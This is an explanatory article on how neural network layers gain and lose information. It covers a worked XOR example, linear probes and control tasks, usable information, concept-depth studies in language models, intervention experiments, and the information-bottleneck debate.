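# How knowledge changes from layer to layer in neural networks

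## Layers, representations and what counts as knowledge

A neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a photograph or a passage of text, into an output through many simple arithmetic steps. These steps are grouped into layers, and each layer works on numbers that earlier layers produced. A training algorithm, rather than a programmer, sets the network's weights, adjusting these millions or billions of numbers until the outputs fit a large set of examples. The people who build a network therefore know its design and can see its outputs, but they do not know in advance what its layers will compute.

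In 2014, Zeiler and Fergus made pictures of what the parts of an image classifier respond to. They found edges in the early layers and increasingly complex patterns in the deeper ones, as *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), recounts. Later work has tried instead to measure how much of the answer is already present at a given layer and what has been lost by the next. The methods do not always agree, partly because they count different things as knowledge.

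### What a layer computes

The smallest part of a network is the unit. It multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds the products and a constant, and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function. In *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2024) call the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, perhaps the most common choice of function. It leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Without the nonlinear function, a stack of weighted sums would be equivalent to a single weighted sum. A simple layer is a row of units that all take the same inputs, and the numbers it outputs for a given input are its representation of that input. For example, a layer of a thousand units represents each photograph as a point in a thousand-dimensional space.

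A neural network classifier usually ends in a linear classifier, which takes a weighted sum of the last representation and compares it with a threshold. This splits the space of representations along a straight line, or a flat surface in more dimensions, with one answer on each side. A concept is linearly readable if such a boundary can separate examples of it from everything else.

Many simple concepts are not linearly separable. For two bits, each on (1) or off (0), a line can separate "both are on" from the other cases, and likewise "at least one is on", but no line can separate the cases where exactly one bit is on. This function is called XOR, and Minsky and Papert proved in 1969 that a single unit cannot compute it.

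### Two random bits

One hidden layer (a layer between input and output) is enough to compute XOR. In the small network that Jurafsky and Martin work through, the hidden layer's two units are h1 = relu(x1 + x2) and h2 = relu(x1 + x2 − 1), and the output is h1 − 2h2.

| x1 | x2 | h1 | h2 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

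The unit h1 counts the bits that are on, and h2 responds only when both are on. The two middle rows have the same hidden representation, (1, 0). Merging them lets a straight line separate the two XOR classes, but it also loses information, because no one can tell from (1, 0) alone which bit was on.

Suppose that x1 and x2 are independent fair coin flips. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely, so the input holds two bits. Half the time x1 and x2 are equal, and both values can be recovered from the hidden layer, which gives two bits. The other half of the time, only the fact that they differ can be recovered, which gives one bit. The hidden layer therefore holds 1.5 bits on average, and the output holds one.

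| | Input | Hidden layer | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information about the input | 2 bits | 1.5 bits | 1 bit |
| Information about XOR | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Best linear accuracy on XOR | 75% | 100% | 100% |
| Information about x1 | 1 bit | 0.5 bits | 0 bits |
| Best linear accuracy on "was x1 on?" | 100% | 75% | 50% |

A single hidden layer makes XOR linearly separable but discards some of the information about x1. On the raw input, a line can classify at most three of the four XOR cases correctly. For example, "at least one is on" is wrong only when both are on. After the hidden layer, a line classifies all four correctly. Whether x1 was on is trivial to read from the input, but the hidden layer merges two cases that differ in x1. A classifier can only guess between them, so its accuracy cannot exceed 75%.

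### Information present and information readable

The fall in the first row of that table is consistent with a general rule for plain stacks of layers. The data-processing inequality, a basic theorem of information theory, states that I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y) whenever Z depends on X only through Y. Here I is mutual information, the number of bits of information one variable provides about another. The theorem applies to a plain stack because each layer depends on earlier layers only through the one directly before it.

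*On the Upper Limit of Separability* (2017) gives a version of the following proof for classification. Take a label T, a layer A, and a layer B computed from A alone. The information that A and B together carry about T equals both I(T; A) + I(T; B | A) and I(T; B) + I(T; A | B), where the bar means "once this is known". Since B is computed from A alone, it adds nothing once A is known, so I(T; B | A) is zero. This leaves I(T; A) = I(T; B) + I(T; A | B). The last term cannot be negative, so B cannot carry more information about T than A does. They carry equal information about T only when B keeps everything in A that bears on T, which the hidden layer above does when T is XOR but not when T is x1.

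Later layers cannot hold more information about an image than the raw pixels do, but they can be more useful to a classifier. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) trained a separate linear classifier, called a probe, on each layer of several image networks and found that probes on deeper layers made better predictions. They argued that a network distils representations that are convenient to compute with, and that information content is the wrong measure of this. They illustrated the difference with a photograph of a lion, shown once as a printout of the raw file and once as a picture. The printout contains more information, but only the picture would let a person recognise the lion in time to escape.

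Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020) turned this idea into a definition in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*. The definition starts with a fixed family of predictors, such as all linear classifiers that output probabilities. The usable information about a label is how much the family's best achievable prediction loss (the average negative logarithm of the probability given to the right answer) falls when the predictor can use the representation. This equals ordinary mutual information if the family contains every possible function, but with a restricted family, computation can increase it. For example, a reader with unlimited computing power could learn as much about the sender's plans from an encrypted message as from its plain text, but a realistic reader could learn almost nothing from the encrypted message until somebody decrypts it.

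In the XOR network, usable information about XOR for linear classifiers goes from 0 bits at the input to 1 bit at the hidden layer. (Zero may look odd beside the 75% in the table. A line can score 75% by writing off one case, but when the score depends on stated probabilities, confidence on that case costs more than the other three gain, and the best linear predictor says 50% every time.)

The data-processing inequality is a theorem about Shannon's mutual information, and it holds for that quantity. Xu and colleagues describe their measure as violating it. *Data Checklist* (2024) seems to word this better, saying that processing creates no new information and only makes existing information more usable. The theorem is a poor guide to what a classifier with limited data and a limited form can do. For example, engineers routinely clean up noisy images before classifying them, though this could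 never help a perfect classifier. *Does the Data Processing Inequality Reflect Practice?* (2025) analyses a theoretical model in which this sort of processing improves classification by reducing the number of dimensions, and its experiments support the theory.

### The residual stream

Transformers, the networks behind today's language models, are not plain stacks. A transformer handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps one vector for each. In a plain stack each layer replaces the previous representation. In a transformer each layer adds to it, a contrast that *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) sets out as the starting point for looking inside these models:

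- plain stack: new representation = F(old representation)
- transformer: new representation = old representation + F(old representation)

The running vector is called the residual stream, and Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) developed this view of it in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. Each layer adds to it twice. The first addition comes from attention, which copies information from other tokens' vectors, and the second from a small feedforward network that processes each token's vector separately. The stream after any layer therefore equals the token's starting vector plus everything the layers so far have added.

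In a plain stack, information is lost if a layer fails to pass it on, whereas in a residual stream it stays unless some layer writes its negative. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some components do this, clearing space that other layers had filled. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, classify additions to the stream by their direction. An addition at right angles to the stream writes something new, one that points along it strengthens what is there, and one that points against it erases what is there. They acknowledge that this is a rough guide, because a single addition can both write something new and erase something old.

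In the two-bit example, suppose the stream holds three numbers, (x1, x2, 0), and a layer computes XOR with the same two hidden units and adds the result in the third place. The stream is now (x1, x2, XOR), so the layer has formed a new concept and all three properties are linearly readable. If a second layer subtracts x1 from the first place, the stream becomes (0, x2, XOR), and a linear classifier's accuracy at telling whether x1 was on drops to 75%, as in the plain network. The stream still holds both bits of information, because x2 and XOR together determine x1.

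Real language models seem closer to this case than to the plain XOR network. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved that in a standard transformer language model with smooth components, two different prompts almost surely produce different vectors at the last token. The exceptions occupy a vanishingly small set of weight values, which random initialisation avoids and training by gradient descent does not enter. In billions of comparisons on six language models, they found no two prompts with the same vector. They also recovered exact prompts from a layer's vectors by trying candidate tokens at each position until one matched. Uniqueness does not make a prompt easy to recover, however, and *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) attributes the difficulty to computing the answer efficiently.

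The theorem is a limited guide to what a model retains in practice. Changing h1 in the XOR network to relu(1.001·x1 + x2) separates the two merged cases, which now have values of 1.001 and 1. The hidden layer then holds two bits again, and a linear readout can recover x1 perfectly if it can resolve a difference of 0.001. A little noise or rounding would erase that difference. Strict information content depends on differences this small, which is one reason estimates of mutual information in real networks are so contested.

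The data-processing inequality holds for the stream as a whole, across all tokens, but not for one token's vector alone, because attention can bring in information from elsewhere in the text. A measurement at a single token can therefore rise with depth without contradicting the theorem.

### Three meanings of "knowledge"

Researchers who study how knowledge changes from layer to layer define "knowledge" in different ways, and each definition leads to a different conclusion about the knowledge in the hidden layer of the plain XOR network.

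One meaning of knowledge is a concept that an outside classifier can read from the representation. Barez and colleagues define a concept as a distinct, reusable unit of information that can be recognised across contexts, such as "a dog" or "the colour red", and they include concepts that have no human name. In this sense the hidden layer contains XOR. It also contains "at least one is on", which a linear classifier can read there but the output does not use. The weakness of this meaning is that a concept may be readable without the network using it.

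*Layerwise Change of Knowledge in Neural Networks* (Cheng, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) defines knowledge as interactions, which are patterns of input parts that affect the network's output. For example, a dog's eye, nose and mouth form an interaction that affects the score for "dog" only when none of the three is covered. In the XOR network, each bit adds 1 to the output on its own, and the interaction between them subtracts 2. This definition identifies knowledge by its effect on the output and doesn't specify how a layer stores it.

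The remaining meaning is a learned feature, a direction in the representation that responds to a recognisable property of the input. The unit h2 is a clear example, since it responds when both bits are on. Neither hidden unit represents XOR by itself, but the direction h1 − 2h2 does. Barez and colleagues also require that changing a feature changes the network's behaviour, and h2 meets this requirement. Holding h2 at zero changes the output for two "on" bits from 0 to 2, so with a threshold of one half the network computes "at least one is on" instead of XOR.

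Researchers have not agreed on a definition of knowledge. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge this, and concede that no theory guarantees that their interactions match knowledge as people understand it. The meaning of "feature" is also unsettled. According to *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026), it can refer to single neurons, directions or nodes in a circuit, and the ambiguity reflects real disagreement about the right level of analysis. So if one method finds that a layer gains knowledge and another finds a loss, both may be correct.

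### Two kinds of generalisation

Much of the interest in these changes comes from the practical hope that they might help explain generalisation, a network's ability to do well on inputs it has never seen. Generalisation has an easier and a harder form.

In the easier form, the new data are of the same kind as the training data. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025) defines this in-distribution case as one where inputs and labels follow the same joint probability distribution in training and testing. The network's average loss on its training examples is then an estimate of its average loss on the whole distribution, and the estimate improves with more examples. The difference between the two averages is called the generalisation gap.

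Out-of-distribution data break the condition that training and test data come from the same distribution. Sometimes only the inputs change, as when a classifier that learned dogs from photographs taken on grass is shown a dog in a raincoat against a dark background. In other cases the relation between inputs and labels changes, as when a classifier of cats and dogs is shown a fox. The term "out-of-distribution" covers both cases without distinguishing them, as *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out for systems that learn by trial and error. In *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on deep-learning theory, Zhao (2026) counts distribution shift among the questions that the classical theory of generalisation cannot settle alone.

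The two-bit example can show both kinds of change. If training never includes the case where both bits are on, a network that has learned "at least one is on" fits every training example and any new example drawn the same way, but fails when both bits are on. The question could also change to "was x1 on?". The old output is useless for this, so the usual test keeps the trained network fixed and fits a new linear classifier to one of its layers. On the plain XOR network, that classifier scores 100% from the raw input, 75% from the hidden layer and 50% from the output, because each step towards the XOR answer leaves less information about x1.

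## Reading concepts from each layer with trained classifiers

Probing applies to real networks the test that ended the two-bit example. Alain and Bengio likened their linear probes to thermometers that take the temperature at many places at once. The procedure for any one concept has five steps:

1. Collect examples and label each one according to whether it contains the concept.
2. Run the examples through the frozen network and record the representations at one layer.
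3. Train a linear classifier to predict the labels from some of these representations.
4. Measure its accuracy on the remaining ones.
5. Repeat at every other layer with a fresh classifier.

For a concept with D possible labels, the probe computes softmax(Wh + b). Here h is the layer's representation, W and b are the numbers that training adjusts, and softmax turns D scores into D probabilities. Fitting such a classifier is a convex problem, meaning that training cannot get stuck in a solution that is only locally best. A bad score at one layer is therefore not the result of an unlucky start. (Nearest-neighbour probes, which give a new example the label of the most similar training examples, need no fitting at all.)

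Alain and Bengio probed ResNet-50, an image classifier, for the 1,000 classes in its training data. A probe on the input had an error rate of 99%. The error rate was 94% after the first of the network's 16 blocks of layers and 31% after the last, and it rose only once in between, from 76% to 77%. Training directly pushes only the last layer to make the classes linearly separable, so the steady improvement in earlier layers is a by-product.

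A curve like this can appear without training, so it does not show that training created the improvement. In a small network for handwritten digits, the probes' error fell from 8% to 2% across the layers before the network was trained, because random weights followed by ReLUs happen to be useful transformations. Researchers therefore often probe a network with random weights for comparison.

### Control tasks

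Even in a trained network, high accuracy can come from the probe rather than the layer. Most English words have one usual part of speech, so a probe that memorises each word's usual tag will do well on any layer that preserves word identity.

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) measured how much a probe can memorise. They used ELMo, a language model from 2018, and a set of 45 part-of-speech tags. For their control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word occurred, so "cat" might always count as an adverb. A probe can predict these tags only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. They defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones.

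| Probe on ELMo's first contextual layer | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

Adding a large hidden layer to the linear probe raises accuracy by 0.1 points on real tags and by more than 20 points on random ones. The small gain on real tags may therefore have nothing to do with ELMo.

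Measuring selectivity also changed which layer looked better. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first contextual layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but it was more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggested that the probe might be more accurate on the first layer because word identity is easier to read there.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticised control tasks because random tags remove the ambiguity of real language, so the best model for a control task simply memorises. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found a more basic problem. A control task is meant to isolate what the probe does by itself, but accuracy on random tags dropped substantially when the representations came from a model with random weights. Accuracy also varies between layers of the same model. Hewitt and Liang's figures imply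 that the same linear probe scored 71.2% on random tags from the first layer and 65.2% from the second. Selectivity thus depends both on the probe's capacity and on how clearly a layer marks word identity. It seems a good guide for choosing between probes on one layer, but a weaker one for ranking layers.

### Usable information

Another remedy is the usable information of Xu and colleagues, which makes the choice of probe part of the measure. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, write it as follows:

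- H_V(Y | R) = the lowest average of −log f[R](Y) that any predictor f in the family V can reach
- I_V(R → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | R)

R is the representation, Y is the label, and f[R](Y) is the probability that f assigns to the true label given R. H_V(Y) is the lowest loss without R. Training a probe searches for the best f, so the probe's loss on held-out examples estimates H_V(Y | R).

Two layers can have the same probe accuracy but different amounts of usable information. Suppose that two labels are equally common, so H_V(Y) is one bit, and that the best linear probe at each layer is right 90% of the time. If the probe at the first layer gives every answer a probability of 0.9, the usable information there is 0.53 bits. If the probe at the second layer is right and nearly certain on half of the examples, and gives its answers a probability of 0.8 on the rest, the usable information there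 is about 0.64 bits.

The choice of V, the set of classifiers allowed, is a hypothesis about how a layer encodes a concept. Hewitt and colleagues point out that without any limit on V, a code giving every sentence its own serial number would be as informative as the representations of BERT, Google's 2018 language model. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* had concluded from the data-processing inequality that probing was not meaningful. Hewitt and colleagues concluded instead, as Alain and Bengio had, that mutual information is the wrong measure. Under their approach, every probing result depends on which V was chosen.

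*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) notes that the usable information a representation gives about a label generally differs from what the label gives about the representation. Usable information also doesn't measure how many examples a probe needs. Minimum description length probing, which Voita and Titov proposed in 2020, accounts for this by measuring the bits needed to transmit both the labels and the probe.

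### What a layer adds to an earlier one

Comparing a layer's score with that of a baseline, such as the network's input layer, can hide what the layer contributes. For example, a layer could represent the part of speech of ambiguous words like "record", which can be a noun or a verb depending on context, but nothing about unambiguous words. Because ambiguity is fairly rare, a probe on this layer would do worse than a probe on the words themselves, and the layer would seem to contribute nothing.

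Conditional probing avoids this by giving the probe both sources. If B is the baseline representation and h is the layer's, the measure is

performance with (B, h) − performance with (B, 0)

where the zeros only fill the place of the missing layer. A layer does not lose points for dropping something that B still supplies. With log loss as the measure of performance, the difference estimates H_V(Y | B) − H_V(Y | B, h), the usable information that h adds once the probe already has B.

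Hewitt and colleagues applied this to ELMo. For B, they used the word embeddings, which are the vectors that represent each word before any context. The figures are in bits.

| Property | Layer score minus baseline score: layer 1, layer 2 | Conditional: layer 1, layer 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 0.20, 0.16 | 0.22, 0.20 |
| Grammatical relation | 0.99, 0.81 | 1.00, 0.87 |
| Named entity | 0.24, 0.23 | 0.25, 0.24 |
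| Sentiment | 0.18, 0.13 | 0.17, 0.13 |

Conditional probing removes half of the apparent loss of part-of-speech information between the layers. The effect was clearer in RoBERTa, a transformer with twelve layers. The ordinary comparison showed part-of-speech information decaying in the later layers. Conditional probing showed that the part already available from the word embedding decayed, while the part that depends on context persisted into much deeper layers. Conditioning did not change the trend for named entities or sentiment. So when a probe's accuracy falls with depth, the network may have lost the word's identity but kept the information it derived from context.

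### From syntax to meaning

In the best-known result from probing language models, Tenney, Das and Pavlick (*BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, 2019) found that linguistic properties become available across BERT's layers in roughly the order that older language software computed them. Parts of speech come first, then sentence structure, and later relations of meaning between words, such as which expressions refer to the same person.

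They used edge probing, in which the classifier, or probe, receives only the vectors for the words in question. To locate each property, they gave the probe a weighted average of all the layers and let it learn the weights. As *A Matter of Framing* (2020) explains, a higher weight means the probe is more likely to draw on that layer. They also used cumulative scoring, which gives the probe more and more layers and records where its performance improves.

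The order holds on average, but Tenney and colleagues found that BERT could depart from it on individual sentences, using high-level information about who did what to whom to decide a word's part of speech. The learned weights are also an imperfect measure of each layer's contribution, because a layer whose vectors contain large numbers can contribute a lot with a small weight. The order may be particular to BERT, since *Not All Models Localize Linguistic Knowledge in the Same Place* (2021) reports differences among closely related models.

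In 2024, Jin and colleagues extended the idea to larger language models in *Exploring Concept Depth*. Their probes on Gemma, Llama and Qwen models did well on simple factual tasks in shallow layers, but usually did well on tasks that require inference only in deeper layers. They used the term "concept depth" for the region of layers where a concept becomes readable.

Studies from 2026 have mostly found abstract content in the middle or later layers. In *Exploring Layer Activation Dynamic of CoT via Knowledge Probe*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) had four models work through mathematics and physics problems in fixed stages, and found the content of the relevant theorem in the middle to late layers.

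Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models*, studied how representations of word identity and abstract structure change across layers. They built four-word sequences that follow patterns such as ABBA. "Cat dog dog cat" and "oil pig pig oil" follow the same pattern without sharing a word. They trained probes to name the pattern on sequences from one vocabulary and tested them on another, so memorised words could not help. Accuracy rose in the middle layers, while a second set of probes became worse at identifying the visible word in the same layers.

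Their probes read only what each layer added to the residual stream, not the whole stream. The result therefore shows that the middle layers add more information about the pattern and less about the word, but the stream may still contain information about the word from earlier layers.

How early a probe detects a concept also depends on whether it reads the last token's vector or the average of all the tokens' vectors. Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *What are They Thinking?*, probed seven language models for ambition, investigation, democracy and envy. They had another model write matched pairs of short texts with the same sentence structure, one with the concept and one without. In Llama-3-8B, a probe for ambition on the last token's vector was near chance at the embedding layer, reached 81% after the first transformer layer and rose to 91% by layer 15. A probe on the averaged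 vectors already scored 87% at the embedding layer, where the model has not yet combined any words and the average reflects little more than which words occur. In longer stories, where the concept came and went, the last-token vectors tracked it but the averaged vectors did not.

Abdelwahab and colleagues checked their probes in two ways. They first trained them on shuffled labels, which brought accuracy down to about 50%, and took this as evidence that the probes were not learning the concepts on their own. That conclusion seems too strong because they tested on the real labels, where any probe trained on shuffled ones would score about 50%, however much it could memorise. Hewitt and Liang's control task differs because it uses the same random tags in training and testing. The second check, which is more convincing, cut the ambition probe from 4,096 adjustable numbers to 40, and it still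 reached at least 75% accuracy in three layers of Llama-3-8B.

### Directions from averages

A simpler way to find a concept in a layer is to take the mean representation of examples with the concept and subtract the mean of examples without it. The difference is a direction in the representation. For example, Shou and Guan (2026), in *Mechanistic Decoding of Cognitive Constructs in Large Language Models*, used 200 pairs of short scenarios for each of several factors in jealousy, such as whether a rival did better. They included the day of the week as a placebo, since it should not matter to jealousy. They report that these representations become stable in the middle to late layers of the eight models they studied.

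A difference of means needs no training, but it can miss a boundary that a linear probe would find. In the hidden layer of the plain XOR network, both cases where exactly one bit is on sit at (1, 0). The other two cases sit at (0, 0) and (2, 1), so their mean is (1, 0.5). The two means differ only in h2, and a threshold on h2 alone classifies 75% of the cases correctly. A linear probe classifies all of them correctly because it can also use h1.

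### Henry's concept allocation zones

Most studies report the single layer where a concept is easiest to read. Henry (2026), in *The Concept Allocation Zone*, tried to describe the whole curve instead, for seven concepts in 35 language models with 70 million to 14 billion parameters. The concepts were credibility, certainty, causation, temporal order, sentiment, negation and moral valence, with 250 contrasting pairs of texts for each. Henry measured three quantities at each layer's last token:

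- **Separation** is the distance between the means of the two classes, divided by the typical spread within them: S = ‖mean_A − mean_B‖ / √(½(tr Σ_A + tr Σ_B)). Here Σ is a class's covariance matrix, and its trace, tr Σ, is the sum of the variances in all dimensions.
- **Coherence** is the share of the total variance, over both classes together, that lies along the single direction of greatest variance.
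- **Velocity** is the change in separation from one layer to the next, after smoothing over three layers.

Coherence is hard to interpret alone, since the direction of greatest variance may have nothing to do with the concept. Henry acknowledges a related weakness in separation, which counts spread in every direction, including directions that do not blur the boundary between the classes. In the XOR network's hidden layer, for example, XOR is perfectly linearly readable but has a separation of only 0.63. Whether x1 was on has a separation of 1.83, although no classifier can exceed 75% accuracy on it. A rise in separation therefore suggests that a concept is becoming readable, but a probe would be a better test.

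Henry's main finding is that separation often has several peaks. In the 24-layer model Pythia-1.4B, temporal order peaks at layer 4 and again at layer 12. Henry divides the curve at the valleys between peaks and calls each segment a concept allocation zone. The average was 2.20 zones per concept per model, but this number depends on how large a bump must be to count as a peak. In GPT-2-XL, lowering the threshold from 10% to 0.5% of the highest separation raised the total for the seven concepts from 7 zones to 10. Because the method divides the whole curve into zones, every layer belongs to one, and being in a zone does not set a layer apart.

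Where a concept had two peaks, the difference-of-means directions at those peaks had an average cosine similarity between 0.12 and 0.41, depending on the concept. A similarity of 1 means the directions are identical, and 0 means they are perpendicular. The model might form two distinct representations of the concept, or one direction might turn gradually with depth. In the first version of the paper, from May 2026, Henry described an abrupt transition between two ways of encoding a concept. Henry withdrew that description in the second version, from August, because a later check found no reliable link between the valleys and changes of direction.

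The second version withdrew several other claims. The first version had reported an average of 3.4 zones. It had also reported that concepts tend to appear in the same relative order in different models, with a median rank correlation of 0.47 and positive values in all 26 models. The recalculated median was 0.05, with positive values in 17 of 29 models, a result that chance might produce.

Henry published seven predictions before running the full analysis, and the second version confirms none of them. It does not support three: that the order of concepts is consistent across models, that removing a concept works best in the middle of a zone, and that shallow peaks reflect individual words while deep ones reflect combinations of words. The other four remain open or could not be tested as stated.

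The failure on ordering matters for the idea of concept depth, but it is not decisive. Henry located each concept at the zone with the highest composite score, which also takes width and coherence into account. Using the tallest peak instead brings the median correlation back up to 0.43. Henry's companion study of 17 concepts used the tallest peak and found a median of 0.40, with no negative correlations in 28 models. There seems to be a moderate tendency towards a common order, but one too weak to hold when the definition of a concept's location changes.

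The texts are another source of uncertainty. One language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, wrote all the pairs. When Henry used pairs from a mixture of models, a concept's peak moved by a median of about 9% of the network's depth. Human raters also found that the texts meant to lack moral valence usually expressed the opposite moral judgement, so the measurements for moral valence reflect the difference between good and bad rather than between moral and neutral.

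### Readable but unused

The main objection to probing is that a network may not use the information a probe can extract, as with "at least one is on" in the XOR network. Elazar and colleagues showed in 2021 that information a probe finds in a language model may have no effect on the model's behaviour.

Testing whether a model uses a concept requires an intervention, such as adding the concept's direction to a layer, removing it, or skipping the layer. Henry's results show that such a test can easily become circular, because removing the difference-of-means direction from a layer reduces separation there by construction. Only the effect that reaches the final layer is informative. When Henry instead measured next-token predictions, removing a concept's direction at its peak layer affected them no more than removing it at a matched control layer.

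*Clinical Concept Centers in LLMs* (Vaidyanathan, Nagar and colleagues, October 2026), a study of medical language models, compared reading and intervention at every layer of 11 open models from the Qwen and Gemma families. It used 8,617 hospital discharge summaries, each with a billing code for the main diagnosis, and grouped the codes into 17 broad disease categories. For each category, the study looked for the single best feature of a sparse autoencoder, a model that rewrites a representation as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary.

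The categories were readable at almost every depth. At the best layer, a single feature scored between 0.80 and 0.92 in the Qwen models and between 0.70 and 0.90 in the Gemma models. The score is the chance that a random note from the category activates the feature more than a random note from outside it, so guessing would score 0.5. Scores were nearly as high in the earliest layers.

This early success may partly come from how the text was summarised. Vaidyanathan and colleagues averaged the representations over all of a note's tokens, and the same method let Abdelwahab and colleagues read ambition from word embeddings alone. The notes also included the section that states the diagnosis. However, a bare diagnosis label activated only two or three of a category's ten best features, so the features seem to respond to more than the name of the disease.

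For the intervention, the models had to choose a note's category from a lettered list. Vaidyanathan and colleagues used the autoencoder's features to build a difference-of-means direction for each category, then added it to the residual stream at the last token. They tried every layer and a range of strengths, chose the best combination on half of the notes and measured its effect on the other half. In Qwen3-8B-Base, adding the correct category's direction at layer 23 raised the average probability of the correct letter from 0.376 to about 0.445. Random directions of the same size raised it much less.

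The effect depended strongly on depth, even though readability did not. At some layers of Qwen3-8B-Base, changing the strength of the added direction moved the probability of the correct letter by 0.283. Near the layer where the category was easiest to read, the same change moved it by only 0.022. In all five Qwen models, the best layer for intervention was between about 60% and 85% of the way through the network, and it was never the most readable layer. Hase and colleagues reported a similar mismatch for factual knowledge in 2023. They found that the location of a fact did not predict where editing would work.

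The Gemma models did not show the late band found in the Qwen models. Their best layers were between 2 and 11, in the first quarter of the network, and the effects were much smaller, from 0.001 to 0.019. In two of the six models, the category's direction did no better than random directions.

The Qwen result also warrants caution. The probes read an average over the whole note, but the intervention changed only the last token, so the two measurements used different vectors. The intervention strengths were the same at every layer, although representations grow much larger with depth, so a strength that is large in an early layer can be negligible in a late one. In the printed list of answers, eleven of the disease names appear beside another category's billing codes. "Circulatory", for instance, has the codes for respiratory diseases. If the models were given this list, it is unclear which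 letter they should have chosen.

Adding a concept's direction to a layer may have little effect even when the model uses that layer's information. The layer may already contain enough of the concept, or it may pass the concept on to later layers that need it. Vaidyanathan and colleagues suggest that the models carry the disease category through all stages of processing, and that adding to it has the most effect where the models turn their internal result into an answer.

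In one of their models, II-Medical-8B, information about the disease category hardly reached the output. The model gave the same letter for about 98% of the notes and was right 6.2% of the time, close to chance for 17 options. Yet just before it answered, its representations separated the disease categories more strongly than those of any other model in the study. Adding the correct direction raised the average probability of the right letter from 0.062 to 0.135.

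## Measuring how much information each layer keeps

A probe can only test for a concept that someone has thought to label. Other methods don't need a list of concepts, because they measure how much information about the input survives in a layer's representation as a whole. Much of this work began with, or reacted to, a 2017 claim about why deep learning succeeds.

### The information bottleneck

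The entropy of a variable, H, is the average number of bits needed to identify its value. For example, 4,096 equally likely inputs have an entropy of 12 bits. With X for the input, T for a layer's representation and Y for the label, the two quantities of interest are:

- I(X; T) = H(X) − H(X | T), the information the layer carries about the input
- I(T; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | T), the information the layer carries about the label

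H(X | T) is the uncertainty about the input that remains for someone who knows T. At the hidden layer of the plain XOR network, the two quantities are 1.5 bits and 1 bit. If a layer contains no randomness, the input determines its representation, so I(X; T) equals H(T), the entropy of the representation.

The information bottleneck is a theory of the ideal representation T of an input X. T should contain as much information as possible about the label Y and as little as possible about everything else, which means minimising I(X; T) − β·I(T; Y). The constant β sets how many bits about the input are worth keeping to gain one bit about the label.

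Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017), in *Opening the black box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, claimed that ordinary training pushes layers towards this ideal. They trained small networks on 12-bit inputs, with a yes-or-no label that depended almost entirely on the input. The layers had 12, 10, 7, 5, 4, 3 and 2 units. The hidden units used tanh, which maps any number to a value between −1 and 1.

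To measure information, they divided this range into 30 equal intervals, or bins, and recorded only which bin each unit's output fell into. A layer of three units then has 27,000 possible states. They passed all 4,096 inputs through the network, counted how often each state occurred, and computed both quantities from the counts. They repeated this throughout training for 50 networks with different random starting weights.

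The networks seemed to learn in two phases. The layers gained information about the label in the first few hundred passes through the training data, then lost information about the input over the thousands of passes that followed. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby attributed this compression to the randomness of stochastic gradient descent, which computes each weight update from a small random sample of the examples. They believed compression was largely why the networks did not overfit, meaning fit their training examples but do badly on new ones.

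One of their own results already complicated this, because when they trained on only 5% of the inputs, the compression phase removed information about the label as well as the input.

### Does compression explain generalisation?

In *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning*, Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2019) reproduced the original result. When they replaced tanh with ReLU, the compression phase disappeared from the ReLU layers. The same happened in larger networks trained on handwritten digits, where they used a different method to estimate information.

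When the weight of a single tanh unit is small, its outputs stay near zero and occupy few of the bins used to measure information. As training increases the weight, the outputs spread over more bins and the measured information rises. When the weight becomes very large, nearly every output is close to −1 or 1, so almost all of them fall into two bins and the measured information drops to about one bit. A ReLU has no upper limit, so its positive outputs keep spreading out as the weight grows.

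Saxe and colleagues also found that compression and generalisation don't always occur together. Linear networks generalised well without compressing, and when the number of training examples matched the number of inputs, they overfitted badly, again without compressing. Tanh networks trained on 30% of the data compressed but still overfitted modestly. Tanh networks also compressed just as much when every update used the full training set, so the randomness of training did not cause the compression.

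The original intuition was partly right, because a network can discard information it does not need without any overall compression. In a task with 30 relevant inputs and 70 irrelevant ones, a linear network's information about the irrelevant inputs rose at first, then fell while the network was still learning the relevant ones. Its total information about the input did not fall.

*Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues, 2018) raises the more basic objection that, in a tanh network, neither the fitting phase nor the compression phase can be a change in true mutual information. Tanh never gives two different numbers the same output, so for almost any weights, a tanh layer maps different inputs to different representations, however narrow it is. With 4,096 equally likely inputs, I(X; T) is therefore 12 bits before, during and after training.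 I(T; Y) is constant for the same reason.

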